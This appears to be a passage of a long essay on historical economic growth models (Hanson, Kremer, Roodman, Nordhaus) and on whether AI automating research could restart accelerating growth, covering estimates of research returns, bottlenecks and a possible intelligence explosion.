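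Hanson later gave a different account of the farming transition. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he argues that all transitions are about equally smooth, so growth should have accelerated gradually from around 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Each span is between a third and a half of the doubling time of the preceding growth mode. He cites archaeological finds, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution. But a 95,000-year transition is about forty times longer than the one in his 2000 fit, so he can't use both estimates to support the same model.

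When the essay reached a mailing list, Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, pointed out that Hanson had earlier doubted that any single technology could quickly push the economy into very fast growth. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that the obstacle was the supply of and demand for investment and, as Finney notes, that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. The statistical pattern can't resolve this doubt because it doesn't explain what would produce the next growth mode.

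### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

The view that growth follows a smooth curve and the view that it moves through a sequence of modes both depend on figures for periods without censuses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace these figures to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

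If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times Kremer's estimate, his growth rates before and after that date change from 0.037% and 0.073% a year to 0.041% and 0.048%, and the acceleration almost disappears. If the true figure was twice his estimate, growth slowed after that date. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a reply to Garfinkel, accepts that an error of one and a half times would undo the comparison and that real errors could easily be larger.

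Archaeologists can estimate past populations independently by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, on the assumption that more people leave more of them. The regional series that Garfinkel examined often show a burst of rapid growth within one millennium, which the archaeologists usually attribute to the start of intensive farming there. He considers these series the best-grounded evidence available and thinks they count slightly against steady acceleration.

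The radiocarbon series have problems too. Christiano raises the doubt that a people that settles down and changes its tools and buildings may leave more datable remains without becoming more numerous, so the method could be least reliable during exactly the transitions that matter. He also asks whether "intensive farming" has a definition that doesn't depend on the population curve. If researchers date its start by when population took off, the match between the two proves nothing. Garfinkel wasn't sure that researchers avoid this, and gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon series are close to useless for choosing between the two views.

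The regional evidence also complicates the idea of a single farming transition. According to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, lasting moves to settled life, agriculture, cities and states began at various times between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. If each region jumped at a different date, the world total would rise fairly smoothly, so global data can show continuous growth even when growth in every region came in jumps.

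### Proportional growth, or any acceleration at all

Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a feedback exponent B of 1. Kremer made this version of the claim, and *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, similarly describes growth rates that span five orders of magnitude and rise roughly in line with total output. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, he got a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes steady growth (B = 0) but is well below proportional growth (B = 1).

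Roodman objected that this is the wrong dividing line, because growth accelerates whenever B is above 0. His estimate of 0.55 is just above Garfinkel's range, and it comes from data on output, including the industrial era, rather than population up to 1700. Garfinkel's result is therefore good evidence against Kremer's exact equation but poor evidence against acceleration in general, since it is compatible with anything from no acceleration before 1700 to a good deal of it.

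Roodman also objects that saying growth "roughly" followed a curve means little until someone states how large the deviations may be and whether one affects the next. Without that information, any curve fits, because every mismatch can be attributed to error. Roodman's model includes random shocks and assigns a probability to every possible history, so the actual history can turn out to be improbable under it. Hanson's fit and most of the regional comparisons don't specify deviations in this way. Roodman's standard is the right one, although it also produced evidence against his own model, under which the nineteenth-century figures were improbable.

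Hanson's modes also satisfy Roodman's condition. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the doubling time then halved 7.9 times in the shift to farming. During farming, output doubled 7.6 times, and the doubling time then halved 7.2 times in the shift to industry. Averaged over whole modes, the growth rate therefore rises roughly as output to the power 0.9, so B is about 0.9 in the long run even though it is 0 within each mode. Roodman points out that a continuing cascade of such revolutions would also end in a singularity. With Hanson's numbers, the mode after next would begin about five months after the 2.3-week mode took over, and would last about a day. Finding that B is above 0 over ten thousand years therefore doesn't show whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in steps.

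Christiano defends the view that growth accelerated smoothly. He argues that a model with three exponentials has more adjustable numbers, and each particular setting of them is less likely in advance, so it should be preferred only if it fits the data much better. In his view, the only reason to consider three modes is the popular belief in an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and someone who distrusts old population figures should distrust that belief too. He adds that three simple exponentials fit the data after 1500 very badly, because the growth rate kept rising for centuries.

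Garfinkel replied that a transition need not look like two exponentials added together. Hanson's model allows for this, since its low value of *a* lets a jump take four centuries, but it needs one more adjustable number per transition. Garfinkel also noted that some of the growth after 1500 may have come from a one-off event, the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in the Old World.

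Christiano's best numerical argument compares population at widely separated dates. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 0. With some 200 million people in the year 0, that leaves about 15,000 in 10,000 BCE, compared with the usual estimate of 4 million. So growth must have sped up at some point. But Christiano counts the two centuries after 1500 as part of the farming era. If population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, which is possible given the errors in the estimates, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise before the year 0, or about 2 million people in 10,000 BCE. That is close enough to the usual estimate that growth need not have accelerated before 1500.

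They also disagree about how much weight to give historians' explanations. Garfinkel lists ways farming societies differed from industrial ones, including their reliance on plants and animals for energy, slow transport, mostly uneducated and unfree people, missing financial and legal institutions, and almost no organised research. Christiano answers that a long list makes a jump less likely, because independent changes would arrive at different times and add up to a gradual rise. Garfinkel thinks the changes weren't independent. He cites Robert Allen's account, in which growing trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines made organised research profitable. Christiano grants that the move from hunting to farming is a better candidate for a jump, since people can steadily increase the food they grow but not the food they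 find.

By the end, Garfinkel and Christiano weren't far apart. Garfinkel considered jumps and noisy continuous growth at least comparably plausible, and thought the premodern record might be too messy for either. Christiano summed up what history implies about future acceleration as "maybe, maybe not".

### Evidence that could settle the matter

The two views differ most over the farming era. Roodman's curve implies that the growth rate rose about 14-fold over the seven doublings between 5000 BCE and 1500, while the view that farming was a single mode implies that the rate stayed about the same, apart from disasters and recoveries. A difference that large would show up even in data with errors of a factor of two if the estimates for several dates were independent of one another and of any theory of population growth, but the current estimates are not.

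Regional population series could help if archaeologists dated the arrival of farming from seeds, bones and tools before looking at population. If region after region had a steady growth rate before that date, a jump soon after and a steady rate from then on, that would favour distinct growth modes. Breaks scattered at random would favour a continuous process with shocks, which Christiano says can easily produce curves that look like two exponentials spliced together. He considers China's population series the only one good enough to provide evidence on its own. A fair comparison would fit both models to China's series with the same allowance for measurement error, and judge them on years left out of the fit.

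The choice between the two views matters because they imply different amounts of warning. If growth followed a hyperbola with B at 0.55, starting from the 3.6% rate of 2000 to 2019, it would take about 30 years to reach 9% and another 14 to reach 30%. Governments would see growth rates rise for decades before the fastest part began.

A jump would give far less warning. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson imagines that growth is 6% in 2040 and rises by half a point in 2041, which is no more than an ordinary fluctuation. If the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks and the transition is as sharp as the fitted one to industry, the extra growth multiplies by about 4.3 every year. Total growth is then about 8% in 2042, 15% in 2043 and 47% in 2044, and by 2045 output is doubling every five months. If the transition were instead as sharp as the fitted one to farming, the new mode's weight would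 go from 10% to 90% in about six weeks, and the whole change could happen between two annual growth measurements.

Total output may be the wrong thing to watch, however. Christiano notes that a sector doubling every one to two years adds about five percentage points to growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy, and people could have seen it growing for years before that. But most such sectors never come to dominate the economy. Hanson observes that fast-growing processes almost always slow down as the size of the rest of the economy begins to limit them. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, while world output still took about fifteen years to double.

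## The view that the long acceleration has ended

Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and recent output growth has been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts. The simplest explanation is that Kremer's loop, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people, broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If so, the acceleration was a phase that has ended. Growth would speed up again, as both the hyperbolic and growth-mode models predict, only if something other than a growing population supplied the ideas.

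### Richer families, fewer children

In Kremer's basic model, better technology always leads to more people. That was roughly true while most families lived close to subsistence, but it stopped being true with the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and the population grows fast because families still have many children. Birth rates fall later, when parents expect their children to survive and schooling makes each child more expensive. Population growth then slows, and some countries, including Japan and Italy, already have shrinking populations. A richer society can still pay for more research, but getting richer no longer increases the number of people available to do it.

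World population growth has fallen from a peak of 2.1% a year in 1968 to about 0.85%, or some 70 million people a year. In its 2024 projection, the UN expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that in 2022 the UN had expected the population to stay at its peak level until 2100. He also cites a report that the global fertility rate may already have fallen below the level that keeps a population constant. Growth continues for decades after fertility falls below that level, because large generations of young people are still reaching childbearing age.

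World output is population multiplied by output per person, so the fall in population growth since 1968 has directly lowered output growth by about 1.25 percentage points, even if output per person grows as fast as before. Any resulting slowdown in new ideas would lower output growth further.

### How the population curve bends

The physicist Yakovenko tested von Foerster's hyperbola on data up to 2023 by plotting 1 divided by the population. On a hyperbola with B = 1, this fraction falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singular date, so any departure is easy to see. Between about 1800 and 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend above that line.

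He describes the bend with a formula that physicists use for two curves that approach each other and then veer apart:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here N is the population, t is the date and C is a constant. Long before 2030, the 32 makes almost no difference and the formula is close to an ordinary hyperbola. Near 2030, the 32 dominates, and the population peaks at 8.23 billion in that year instead of becoming infinite. With a small correction for the earliest years, the formula fits population totals well from 1700 to 2023.

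The formula does much worse on growth rates. Its growth rate peaks at about 1.6% a year in 1998, but actual growth peaked thirty years earlier at a higher rate. For 2026 it gives about 0.4%, half the actual figure. The population in Yakovenko's own data was 8.06 billion in 2023, so at the current pace it would pass his predicted maximum in about 2026 and still be growing.

The formula is also symmetrical around 2030, so it requires the population to fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. That decline comes from his choice of formula, not from data on births. Yakovenko accepts that the peak might come a decade or two later, but considers this a tiny delay on the scale of human history. The evidence that the population has left the hyperbola is much stronger than the evidence for his peak date, because the bend is visible in the data whatever formula he uses. The bend also fits Korotayev's reading of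 the singular date as an inflection point.

Yakovenko finds that no single curve fits the whole population record. Before 1700, the population follows a slower curve that would reach infinity only in the year 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year quadruples, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. The early part of this result depends on the same uncertain population estimates that Garfinkel criticised. If the result holds, the population followed the hyperbola that would reach infinity in the present century for only about three hundred years.

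### More researchers for the same growth

A smaller population would matter less if a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a steady rate, as some models from around 1990 assumed. The economist Charles Jones objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of scientists and engineers in rich countries had multiplied since 1950 without any rise in productivity growth. In his alternative, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, technology grows at the rate

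g = s × L / A^d

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, s is a constant, and d measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If d is 0, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth and a rising number produces acceleration. If d is above 0, A^d rises as technology improves, and L has to rise equally fast just to keep g where it is. In the long run, technology therefore grows at n/d, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers.

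Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the number of researchers in a field by dividing its research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. They then divided the field's growth rate by that number to get research productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew steadily by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but the estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much growth as before, a fall of roughly 7% a year. They also found that research productivity had declined for crop yields and medicine, and in most of the American firms they examined.

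A single technology can run out of improvements while researchers move on to newer ones, so the figures for the whole American economy matter more. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. These figures are calculated as if research alone drove the economy's productivity, although education, trade and better management also contribute.

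If technology grows by 1.5% a year while research productivity falls by about 5%, d is a little over 3. With d rounded to 3, research effort must rise by roughly 4.5% a year to keep technology growing at 1.5%.

| Number of researchers | Growth of technology, starting from 1.5% a year |
|---|---|
| Rises by 4.5% a year | Stays at 1.5% |
| Rises by 0.85% a year, like world population now | Falls towards 0.3% |
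| Stays constant | Halves in about 22 years and keeps falling |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | Falls towards zero, with technology never reaching 80% above its present level |

The slowdown could still be a long way off. Only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher, so the number of researchers could rise tenfold without any population growth. At 4.5% a year, that increase would take about half a century, but it would only hold growth steady. Acceleration would require research effort to grow faster.

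The case that acceleration has ended requires both that new ideas are getting harder to find and that population no longer grows as technology improves. The first condition isn't enough alone, because growth still accelerates in Kremer's model when ideas get harder to find, as long as population keeps growing in response to better technology.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argues that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine changed daily life in the United States in ways that could happen only once. By his estimate, US total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, grew barely a third as fast after 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970. Computers and the internet brought a revival from 1994 to 2004, which then faded. Roodman gives aviation as a similar example. The first Moon landing and the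 Boeing 747 are both more than half a century old, and progress since then has been much slower than in the fifty years before.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Even if growth is slow now, it could be about to take off if computers were taking over a growing share of production. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in American data. He defines a "singularity" as growth above 20% a year, a much weaker condition than growth to infinity.

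His analysis depends on how easily information can replace other things, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Computing has become cheaper very quickly, but it can't replace food, and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a larger share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, so the fast-growing part of the economy comes to dominate and total growth rises. If it is below 1, they spend a smaller share, and the slow-growing parts eventually limit total growth.

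Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed labour force, information capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years, even though the rate of improvement never changes, because information capital helps produce more information capital and labour becomes less and less of a constraint. He derived six tests from this model and added one about consumer spending.

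| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industries whose prices fall fastest take a larger share of spending | Slightly smaller share, which lowers consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Failed |
| Productivity growth rises | Averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Failed |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passed |
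| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Price relative to wages fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Failed |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Grew slightly more slowly | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software went from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, although the share of computers fell | Passed |
| Wage growth rises | Fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Failed |

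He then extended the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace since 2000, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

Some technologists reply that official statistics miss much of what computers produce, such as free online services. Nordhaus estimated the value of personal internet use from the time people spend on it and got about 0.7% of American output in 2015. Including it would raise productivity growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year. The two tests based on shares of income and capital largely avoid the problem because they don't depend on separating price changes from quality changes.

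A bigger weakness is that the tests could easily miss the early stage of an explosion. The explosion takes about 70 years in Nordhaus's own simulation, so an economy a few decades into it might still show no clear rise in productivity or wages. His straight-line projections also assume that capital's share rises at a constant pace, whereas in his model capital accumulates faster as growth rises. The failed tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way by about 2014, but weaker evidence about the following decades.

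The best-known update is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which the lab revises every month. It keeps three of the six indicators in the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper (productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share) and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because the theory doesn't predict whether it should rise or fall. The ratio might rise if capital accumulates before it produces much, but it could eventually fall if a highly automated economy gets more output from each unit of capital. Nordhaus's failed test on that ratio should therefore be given little weight.

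For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to the years before 2020, usually from 1997, and simulates how far later values could stray from it by chance. A value between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and anything higher counts as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, six of the twelve indicators were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence.

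The two indicators with strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Both have been rising for years, and the lab reports that they are continuing their earlier trends. They count as strong because the simulations are centred on each indicator's 2010 level, so an indicator can reach the top category just by continuing its earlier trend. The lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence of a transformation so far.

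### World growth against the curve in 2026

The IMF's figures don't show explosive growth either. The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* estimates world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). War in the Middle East and high oil prices have lowered the 2026 forecast, while investment in AI has raised it. The IMF describes the world economy as neither simply slowing nor accelerating, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*.

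Roodman's fitted curve has a median singularity date of 2047, which requires growth of about 9% a year at the end of 2026. A singularity in 2063, the late end of his 95% range, would still require 5%. Actual growth is 3.1%, which in his equation puts the singularity around 2085, about 15 years later than growth from 2000 to 2019 implied. A single bad year can exaggerate such a shift, but 2025's growth of 3.5% still gives a date in the late 2070s.

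Some of the growth in world output also comes from poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Roodman mentions China as an example and notes that this catch-up growth is limited. A country can grow fast by adopting existing technology, without anyone finding new ideas, so world growth may have held up better than technological progress.

The strongest recent sign of a pick-up comes from the United States. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson thinks firms have finished an investment phase and are starting to get results from AI.

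CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* interprets the present rise in productivity less hopefully, as more like the one after the 2009 financial crisis than the boom of the late 1990s. In the late 1990s, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%, whereas after the crisis measured productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell. The IMF's forecast that American output will grow by only 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 supports the comparison. Higher productivity would still be welcome, but acceleration also requires output to grow faster.

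### Earlier slowdowns and the wait for evidence

The main reply is that growth has slowed before and then recovered. Roodman points out that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that the present one could be a pause of about a century. His model fits twelve thousand years of history better than any steady growth rate, and the sixty years of the present slowdown are a small part of that record.

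The earlier slowdowns are a poor guide to today's, though, because they had different causes. Plagues and the collapse of states killed people or disrupted trade, but the survivors still had large families when food was plentiful, so the population recovered and the loop between people and ideas started again. Today's slowdown comes from people choosing smaller families as they grow richer. More wealth is unlikely to reverse it, so a recovery would probably need a different loop, perhaps one in which AI systems do the work of researchers.

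In a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter takes an intermediate position, arguing that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist for a few doublings of output. About forty years of relative stagnation would then delay the singularity by at least 20 to 40 years compared with Roodman's date. That gives a date from the late 2060s to the late 2080s, about what Roodman's formula gives with recent growth rates. The commenter adds that the delay could be much longer if population growth drove the historical acceleration.

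A gradual return of acceleration would take longer to recognise than a sudden one. If growth started at 3.3% and followed a hyperbola with B at 0.55, it would reach 4.0% after ten years, 5.2% after twenty and 7.2% after thirty. World growth often differs from its average by a percentage point or more in a single year, so it would take about twenty years to distinguish the upward trend from chance variation. A jump to 9% would be obvious within two or three years. One year might not be enough, since growth passed 6% in 2021 as economies recovered from the pandemic.

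The single good year of 2025 is too short a test of whether American productivity growth is accelerating. The revival that began in the 1990s faded after about a decade, so several years of fast growth could be another temporary boost. Even a lasting rise to 2.7% would be a one-time increase unless growth kept rising. For world output, the clearest proof of acceleration would be two successive doublings, the second faster than the first. On the hyperbola that starts at 3.3% growth, the two doublings would take about 29 years, or about 11 if growth had already reached 9%.

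## The view that AI will restart the acceleration

Richer families have fewer children, but they buy more computers. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, a richer world could again have more researchers, and their ideas would make it richer still. This would restore the loop that falling birth rates broke. The new loop could run much faster than Kremer's, because raising and educating a person takes two decades, whereas a company can start another copy of a trained AI model within minutes.

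Growth would then accelerate only if the number of AI researchers rose fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The condition for acceleration

A small extension of Jones's equation makes this exact. Suppose technology grows at the rate

g = s × R^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology, R is research input (the number of researchers, human or artificial) and s is a constant. The exponent β is Jones's d, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.

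With a fixed number of human researchers, R never changes, so B is −β and growth slows. Now suppose AI does all the research on AI software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

g = s × A^(λ − β)

The feedback exponent B is therefore λ − β, and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Economists often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress at first, but ideas then get harder to find and progress eventually slows to its original rate. By that time, technology has doubled r times. If r is above 1, the software has improved more than enough to double the number of AI researchers again.

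For the American economy as a whole, the figures from Bloom and his colleagues imply an r of only about one-third (β is about 3 if λ is 1). Automating research would not be enough to restart the acceleration there. But AI that can do other kinds of work creates another loop, because extra output pays for machines that do jobs people do now. Let α be the share of output that comes from inputs people can make more of, such as machines and buildings, while the rest comes from inputs in fixed supply. Suppose also that constant shares of output go to research and to new machines. If output grew at a steady rate, research input and the stock of machines would grow at that rate too. In the long run, technology would contribute r times that rate to growth, and machines would contribute α times that rate. If the two contributions add up to more than the rate itself, growth can't stay steady and keeps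 rising. The condition is

r + α > 1

Labour receives roughly 60% of income today, and spending more money does not quickly produce more people, so α is at most about 0.4. With r at one-third, the sum is below 1. If AI and robots could do everything people do, only land and other natural resources would remain in fixed supply. If those received 10% of income, α would be 0.9 and the sum would be above 1.2. Growth could then accelerate even though ideas kept getting much harder to find. In Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth, Tom Davidson similarly found that many standard growth models predict an explosion once machines can replace labour.

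### Estimates for AI software

The loop could close first in software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can use better software in its research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. They define an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

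The starting AI workforce would be very large. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once they allow for error, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI researchers as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models.

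The main evidence on whether this workforce would keep growing comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimates r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1.

Averaging across the three fields, Chan and colleagues get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so B is 0.39 and each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. The table applies their method to other values of r, keeping β at 1.01.

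| r | B | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | −0.27 | 121% | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.39 (their average) | 0.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 53% | 9 months |

At ten times the present pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks, but by then every accelerating path is close to the point where the curve reaches infinity. The time left before this singularity is 1/(B × g), so when g has risen tenfold, nine-tenths of the time has passed. In the average case, the pace reaches ten times today's after 17 months and becomes infinite after 19. The forecast therefore relies on the equation near the point where it must fail. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 because progress will run into physical limits, but they don't know how far away those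 limits are.

The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated effort should keep the gain below twofold. The most likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate attributes progress from more chips to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias and say that r would be lower if computing power stopped growing quickly.

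Other errors could work in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. They also count researchers without regard to quality, although a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of people who had published in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. They attribute the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

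### Models of the wider transition

Davidson's later model, published in 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. It assumes that the range of tasks AI can do depends on the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and that AI speeds up research on chips and software. *The AI explosion might never happen*, whose author expects a slower transition, reports the model's median as 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. These figures describe what AI could readily do, and companies might take much longer to use it.

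Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed a dozen arguments about whether output would grow explosively, meaning ten times as fast as is typical in today's most advanced economies. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In their view, many objections rest on a limit to growth without an estimate of how much growth that limit would still allow. A shortage of land, for example, might stop growth only after output had risen a hundredfold. They also caution against confidence in their own estimate, because it applies economic models to growth rates far beyond those on which anyone has tested them.

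*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adds investors who decide how much to spend based on what AI is worth. Expanding quickly costs them extra. It combines a model of how computing power improves AI, a model of which tasks AI can take over, and a growth model in which ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI offers it as an interactive tool, so the growth it projects depends on the assumptions each user chooses.

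*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest result. It models several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. In a simple simulation that assumes full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, growth reaches a singularity within six years. This is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds for the whole century, because the six years start only once software research has been fully automated. The small share of automation elsewhere matters because feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can do so together, as the condition r + α > 1 illustrates.

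### When the slowest task sets the pace

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the tasks AI can't improve may determine growth. This is Nordhaus's case of an elasticity of substitution below 1. In farming, for example, machines and fertiliser made farmers many times more productive, but people did not want many times more food, so farming became a small share of the economy. Charles Jones later compared the tasks AI can't improve to the weak links in a chain in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

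Suppose a product takes ten hours of work to make, one hour for each of ten tasks, and AI automates nine of the tasks so that they take no human time. The last task still takes an hour. If everyone who did the other nine can switch to it, output rises tenfold and then stops rising. If nobody can switch, because the last task requires rare skills or a scarce machine, output does not rise at all. If AI instead automates tasks that account for only 2% of the hours, output rises by about 2%, even if all the workers can switch.

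A tenfold rise in output could still come quickly. If AI took over the nine tasks within twenty years, output would grow by about 12% a year over that period, faster than the world economy has ever grown for so long. Weak links limit the total rise in output, and they rule out a singularity unless AI eventually does the remaining tasks too, but they don't by themselves prevent a period of explosive growth.

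Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives a much smaller estimate. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that he expected AI to affect within ten years, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, which gives a total productivity rise of about 0.7% over the decade. The calculation is reasonable for AI that does a limited set of existing jobs more cheaply. But it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of discovery, so it is weak evidence about the research loop. The estimate would also rise in proportion if AI affected a wider range of tasks.

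Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation keeps advancing fast enough. In the ten-task example, output doubles again if AI takes over half of the remaining hour, and again if it takes over half of what is left. Output therefore doubles every year only if the part that AI can't do halves every year, and growth accelerates only if each halving takes less time than the last. This is possible in principle, but nobody knows whether the last tasks will be easy or hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good data on which tasks those will be.

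### Chips, experiments and time

AI research has its own weak link, the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If a company gained millions of AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have very little computing power for experiments.

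How much this matters depends on how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the compute needed for the largest runs and for the experiments by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AI researchers got better at this, they could skip most of the large experiments.

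Algorithms themselves may also depend on scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss evidence that most of the past gains from better algorithms appear only in models trained with a lot of computing power. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms no longer help, and capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips. This might be less of an obstacle than it looks. Companies added chips every year, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large models. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found different ones.

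Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. On the path with r at 1.39, the third doubling of software efficiency takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, so a company couldn't train a new model from scratch during either. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach a singularity only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, as on the double exponential curves Roodman describes. Companies could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training with less computing power, but it is unclear how much time either approach could save.

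Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the internet will not have enough text to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI models can now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers easily. AI research has some of this advantage, since a computer can measure whether a program runs faster. Biology has much less of it, because checking an answer can require months of laboratory work.

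Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* combines several of these obstacles. It predicts that AI will become central to developing new models, but that adding more agents and chips will also produce more repetition and waste, so progress would look more linear than exponential. This is plausible, but it depends on these losses growing as fast as the AI workforce, and nobody has measured them.

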